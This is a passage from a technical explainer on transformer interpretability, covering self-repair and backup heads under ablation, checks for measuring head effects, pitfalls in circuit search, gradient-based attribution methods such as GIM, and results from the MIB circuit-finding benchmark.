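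Balef and colleagues measured performance with ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random row with one label above a random row with the other. Like accuracy, it has a ceiling and may not show a loss in logits. The August study used the logit difference partly for this reason.

The disagreement isn't settled for all tabular models. Balef and colleagues saw the clearest recovery in TabPFN(v2), which the August study didn't test. The only models both projects tested were TabICL and LimiX-2M. Their interventions also differed, and skipping a layer is a harsher change than resample ablation.

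Two other results suggest that tabular models have more layers than they need. Balef and colleagues trained a small model that applies one layer six times, and it performed almost as well as a version with six separate layers. Cannistraci and Vogt, in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced up to about 94% of the blocks with a simple linear map and preserved performance. But a block that a linear map can replace may still do necessary work, so this result doesn't show that the replaced blocks have no effect.

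These findings are weak evidence about single heads in language models, because they concern whole layers and the August study covers only tasks with two possible answers. They do show that a model can be robust without self-repair.

### Five checks

Five checks are worth making before treating a head's distance from the diagonal as evidence of repair or indirect help. The first four can show that there is no gap to explain. The fifth requires a suspected cause of the gap, so it makes sense to do it last.

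1. Repeat the measurement with a second kind of ablation, correcting for the replacement's own direct contribution. If the head moves to the other side of the diagonal, the gap may come from the replacement.
2. Hold the final normalisation scale at its clean value. Rushing and Nanda suggest this as one way to keep the model closer to its ordinary state. Each block also has normalisations of its own. Freezing only the final one leaves later components free to respond as they normally would.
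3. Plot individual tokens as well as averages, because an average on the diagonal can combine repair on some tokens with indirect help on others.
4. Report an interval for the gap. Calculate D − T for each text and then the uncertainty of its mean, since separate intervals for D and T ignore the fact that both come from the same texts.
5. Ablate the head together with any suspected backups and calculate the interaction.

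Here is an invented head that passes the first two checks:

| Measurement | D − D′ | T | Distance below the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample ablation | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean ablation | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Resample ablation, final scale frozen | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The two ablations agree closely, and the normalisation accounts for only 0.08 of the gap. Suppose the remaining gap of 0.42 has a standard deviation of 1.4 across 200 independent texts. The standard error is then 1.4/√200, or about 0.10, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.61.

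Treating every token as independent would make the interval too narrow, because tokens in the same text share much of their context. Even if all 144 heads of GPT-2 small were exactly on the diagonal, about seven would have 95% intervals that excluded it by chance. Measuring the most interesting heads again on new texts guards against mistaking such chance results for real differences.

For the fifth check, suppose that one later head accounts for the whole gap. It could be a backup head or an erasing head:

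| With the final scale frozen | Backup head | Erasing head |
|---|---|---|
| Its contribution in the clean run | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Its contribution without the first head | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| T for the first head alone | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| T for the later head alone | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| T for both heads | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Interaction | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The interaction equals the gap in both cases, so it confirms that the later head is responsible but doesn't show whether that head is a backup or an erasing head. The later head's own total effect distinguishes the two, because removing the backup lowers the correct logit slightly, while removing the erasing head raises it. The total effect of the pair would be misleading on its own, because in the erasing case it is smaller than the first head's total effect, even though the later head provides all of the repair.

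An interaction of 0.15 would leave most of the gap unexplained. Other later components might also be responding, or a third head might have taken over when we removed the backup. We can test this by adding heads to the group, but ablating many heads at once pushes the model further from any state it reaches on real text.

### Choosing heads for a circuit

Researchers often measure heads in order to find a circuit, the small set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. The choice between D and T then determines which heads they find. Suppose we keep every head that scores at least 0.2:

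| Head | D | T | Kept by D | Kept by T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the answer, no repair | 1.2 | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Writes the answer, almost fully repaired | 1.0 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Helps through a later head | 0.02 | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Redundant supplier | 0.03 | 0.02 | No | No |

Neither measure finds the first three heads by itself. Keeping a head if either number is large does, but still misses the redundant supplier.

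McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair while trying to automate this kind of search. They warn that ranking components by total effect doesn't fully reflect how the intact network works, and that the more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. They also warn against relying on direct effects alone, because a later MLP layer may undo part of what a component writes. But since the repair they measured was usually incomplete, they still expect total effects to be somewhat informative.

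Rushing and Nanda are more optimistic. They point out that finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each component is important, not measuring its exact effect. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they would stand out even after losing much of their measured effect. For example, L9H9 in GPT-2 small has a total effect of 0.63 on the names task even after repair, which is more than most of the model's heads contribute directly.

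Rushing and Nanda also say that this argument fails when repair is complete or excessive, which can happen on narrow sets of prompts or with particular tools, and when repair varies enough between components to affect borderline cases. For example, with a cut-off of 0.2, a head that contributes 0.5 passes if later components offset 20% of the effect of removing it, but not if they offset 70%.

The exception for narrow prompts seems the more serious problem, because most circuit studies use narrow prompts, while the evidence that repair is incomplete for single heads comes mainly from ordinary text. On the names task, the three smallest Pythia models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* did slightly better on average without their main retrieval heads, so a search based on total effects could classify that group of heads as mildly harmful.

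The order of the search also matters. Suppose an automated search removes one head at a time and leaves it out if the loss is small. If it first tests the head whose removal is almost fully repaired, it drops that head, and the backup takes over its function. Removing the backup later causes a large loss, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit can produce the right answer, but in a different way from the intact model. If the search tested the backup first, it might drop the backup and keep the original head.

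We can test the finished circuit by ablating everything outside it at once. If the search left out both the repaired head and its backup because each had a small total effect, the answer's logit will fall by much more than those two effects combined. This test doesn't catch the previous mistake of including the backup instead of the original head, but we can catch it by comparing the selected heads' direct contributions with those in the clean run.

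### Gradient-based estimates

Ablating every head or connection in a large model takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. If $c$ is a component's output and $c'$ its replacement, the simplest estimate is

$$\hat T = (c - c') \cdot \nabla_c\,\text{logit},$$

where the gradient $\nabla_c$ gives the change in the logit for a small change in $c$. One run on each of the two texts and one backward pass give this estimate for every component.

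The gradient includes the responses of later components, so it can underestimate a head for the same reason ablation does. If later components offset 70% of every change in a head's direct contribution, however small, the estimate is 30% of D. In the extreme case of McGrath and colleagues' toy model of erasure, one component writes $x$ and a later one writes $-x$, so changing $x$ has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero.

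A backup that switched on only after a large loss wouldn't respond to small changes, so the gradient would reflect the head's full direct contribution, while ablation would hide most of it. Ahmad and colleagues found nearly linear responses, which are evidence against such a threshold, at least on their true-or-false task.

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem inside attention heads. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions with value 1 and ignores a third with value 0. Its output is 1. If we remove the attention score of either of the first two positions, softmax moves all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. If we remove both scores, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

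Edin and colleagues call this "attention self-repair". In the terms used here it is closer to redundancy, because the head's output doesn't change when we remove one score. An earlier head that helps to produce only one of the two scores would have no measurable effect through this route. If it did nothing else, it would lie at the origin of the plot.

The gradient shows why. Let $a_j$ be the score of position $j$, $s_j$ its attention weight, and $g_j$ the amount by which the logit $z$ rises per unit of weight on that position. Rearranging the formula that Edin and colleagues give, we get

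$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big).$$

The sum is the weighted average of $g$ over all positions. A score therefore has a large gradient only if its position has substantial weight and its contribution differs from this average. When all the positions with substantial weight support the answer equally, this difference is close to zero for each of them.

To reduce the problem, Edin and colleagues change how they calculate the gradient while leaving the model's prediction as it is:

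- They calculate the softmax gradient as if the scores had been divided by 2, which spreads the attention weights more evenly.
- They treat the scale of each normalisation as a constant.
- Where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, such as attention weights and values, they halve the gradient.

Suppose the three scores are 4, 4 and 0, with the same values as before. The ordinary gradient for the first score is about 0.0045. After the first change, the weight on the third position rises from 1% to 6%, and the formula gives about 0.030, or half that if we also divide by 2 for the rescaled scores. The correction makes the estimate several times larger, but it is still tiny compared with the loss of nearly 1.0 from removing the first two scores.

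Edin and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by selecting cases in which several positions contributed noticeably to the output. They removed the two largest scores together and compared the loss with the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. The joint loss was consistently larger in Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset. They held the rest of the network fixed, so no later component could cause the difference. Because they selected cases with several contributing positions, the result doesn't show how often this affects attention in general.

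They then tested the complete method on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and six datasets, ranking the words of each input by importance. If the ranking is good, removing the top-ranked words should change the output a lot, while removing the bottom-ranked words should change it little. On the fact-checking dataset, removing the top-ranked words of Llama-3.2 1B's input changed the output by an average of 62% of its original value, compared with 39% for the ordinary gradient method and 60% for AttnLRP, a strong competing method. The new method had the best scores in most combinations of model and dataset.

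The results for internal components were more mixed. In Llama-3.2 1B, the method clearly beat the alternatives in early layers, but integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several intermediate steps, did slightly better in middle and late layers.

The gains may not come from correcting for hidden attention scores. The other two changes alone substantially improved most models. Adding the softmax change helped further in most of them but sometimes made the results worse in Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that spreading the attention weights affects the gradient in other ways, which could also explain the improvement.

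They also offer an answer to how credit should be assigned, which McGrath and colleagues left open. In an analogy they take from Pearl, two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same time, and either shot alone would have killed him. Both soldiers are responsible, even though the prisoner would still have died if only one had fired. By the same reasoning, a head deserves credit for what it did in the intact model, even if the model compensates when that head is ablated, and a backup head deserves none for work it does only after an ablation.

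This is a sensible rule for explaining an output the model has already produced. If we want to know which heads we could delete, the backup heads matter too.

### How well circuit-finding methods work

The MIB benchmark from Mueller and colleagues compares methods by how well the circuits they find reproduce the full model's behaviour. Let $m$ be the logit difference between the correct answers to the original prompt and to an altered one. A circuit's faithfulness is

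$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all ablated})}.$$

To evaluate the circuit, they replace the outputs of everything outside it with the corresponding outputs from the altered prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit gives the same logit difference as the full model.

They calculate this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections and combine the results in two scores. One rewards circuits that perform the task well, which favours helpful components. The other measures how far $f$ is from 1 on average, so a good circuit must also include harmful components such as L10H7. Here are some of the results for the second score on the names task, where lower is better:

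| How the method chooses connections | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| One gradient | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Training a mask over all connections | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Integrated gradients with a varying input performed best on average across the benchmark. Patching performed best for GPT-2 small but not for Qwen, even though it measures each connection's effect exactly and the gradient methods only estimate it. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, patching was worse than random selection at identifying the right connections.

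Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Patching is slow, so they used fewer examples for it. It also tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when we remove many at once. Redundancy and self-repair would both make separate tests less predictive, but they probably aren't the whole explanation. The gradient methods also score connections separately, and the trained mask, which considers many connections at once, isn't the best method overall.

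Integrated gradients may handle redundant suppliers better because the method changes the whole input gradually toward the altered prompt, so both suppliers can weaken together. In the example with scores of 4, 4 and 0, lowering the first score to 0 alone reduces the output by about 0.009, while lowering the first two together reduces it by 0.32. The ordinary gradient predicts a loss of only 0.02 for each score. Averaging the gradient as both scores fall assigns each a loss of 0.16, and the two add up to the joint loss.

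Methods that selected whole components did much worse than those that selected connections. On the names task in GPT-2 small, selection using a single gradient scored 0.36 for components and 0.03 for connections, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues think this is because keeping a component also keeps all of its outgoing connections, which makes the circuit large. Selecting whole heads also works poorly when a head helps through one connection and harms through another, as the duplicate-token heads do in the names task. Path patching can show which of these heads' connections belong in the circuit.
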